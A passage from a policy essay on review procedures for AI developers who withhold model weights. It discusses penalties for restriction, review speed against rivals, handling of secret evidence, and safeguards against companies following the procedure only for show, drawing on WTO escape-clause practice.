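The cryptography decision scores poorly, but Anthropic and OpenAI announced it only on 5 December 2026 and could still improve it by adding a review date and an independent reviewer, without revealing anything about the weaknesses. The restriction is rated "unclear" because outsiders cannot judge whether naming the affected algorithms would help attackers.

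Every institution gave at least some reasons, which are easy to publish, but none faced a penalty for departing from openness. Rosendorff and Milner's model implies that people overuse an exit that carries no penalty. Journals have nevertheless withheld very few papers, probably because scientists who don't publish already lose the credit for their work. A company that sells access to a closed model has no such loss to deter it, so it needs a formal penalty more than a university does.

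### Speed and rivals

The Partnership on AI warned that researchers would resent reviews that moved too slowly for the field. Larkspur's hold took effect on the first day, so the review did not delay any protection, but it did delay people who needed the weights. Open models have recently taken about three to seven months to catch up with closed ones. A 30-day hold would take up a seventh to a third of that time, which is acceptable only if defenders get access during the review. A full panel would also be too expensive for every model. Under the NeurIPS proposal, a single expert could handle material that is private but not hazardous, and a precise trigger would keep most models out of review.

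Rivals can release a similar model while the reviewers are still meeting. If that model's weights are open, Larkspur's release adds less risk, and the reviewers can end the restriction early. Competitors that never promised openness are harder to handle because they pay no deposit and are not subject to a panel. If the procedure is too burdensome, developers will stop making pledges, much as governments turned from the escape clause to antidumping duties.

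A pledge that several developers made together would reduce this problem. Rosendorff and Milner argue that countries tolerate each other's use of an escape clause because each may need it later, and competing developers could have the same reason to tolerate one another's restrictions. Large customers could also require such a pledge in their contracts. Only a law could bind a developer that preferred to promise nothing.

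### Secret evidence

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* argues for publicity on the grounds that "justice cannot abide secrets where people's well being is concerned". But a developer that published its full evidence about a dangerous model might cause the harm it wanted to prevent. Reviewers could examine the evidence privately, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers.

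WTO rules offer a partial solution to excessive secrecy. Trade officials can ask a company that submits confidential information for a public summary, or for an explanation of why it cannot provide one. If they find the confidentiality claim unjustified and the company refuses to release even a summary, they may disregard the information. Reviewers of an AI model could do the same, so that a developer would gain nothing by withholding more from the public than necessary.

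A restriction that rests on secret evidence should be reviewed sooner than one that rests on public evidence, since fewer people have had a chance to find mistakes in the evidence. When the hazard has passed, the reviewers can publish the full record. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity could at least have disclosed in 2012 whether its classified briefing favored publication. These measures would not expose a panel's mistake in time to correct its decision, but panel members would have a reason to be careful if they knew that others would eventually read the evidence.

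### A procedure for show

A company could follow every step and still get the result it wanted. It could set the trigger so low that any profitable model would reach it, or fill the list of reviewers with friends. The Partnership on AI expected people to "game" superficial policies by following their wording while ignoring their purpose. To make this harder, Navaie proposes spot audits and a lottery to decide which claims get an independent check.

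A review panel that had never ruled against a developer after a few years would deserve suspicion, though it might only have seen clear cases. Payments are also harder to fake than consultation, because the trustee either pays out the money or does not. Affected countries can ask a WTO committee to determine whether another country followed the required procedure, and AI developers' customers would need a similar body to hear their complaints.

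Even a company that followed the procedure only for show would have to publish a trigger, a review date and the names of the people who signed the decision. Journalists, customers and rivals could compare these with what the company did next.
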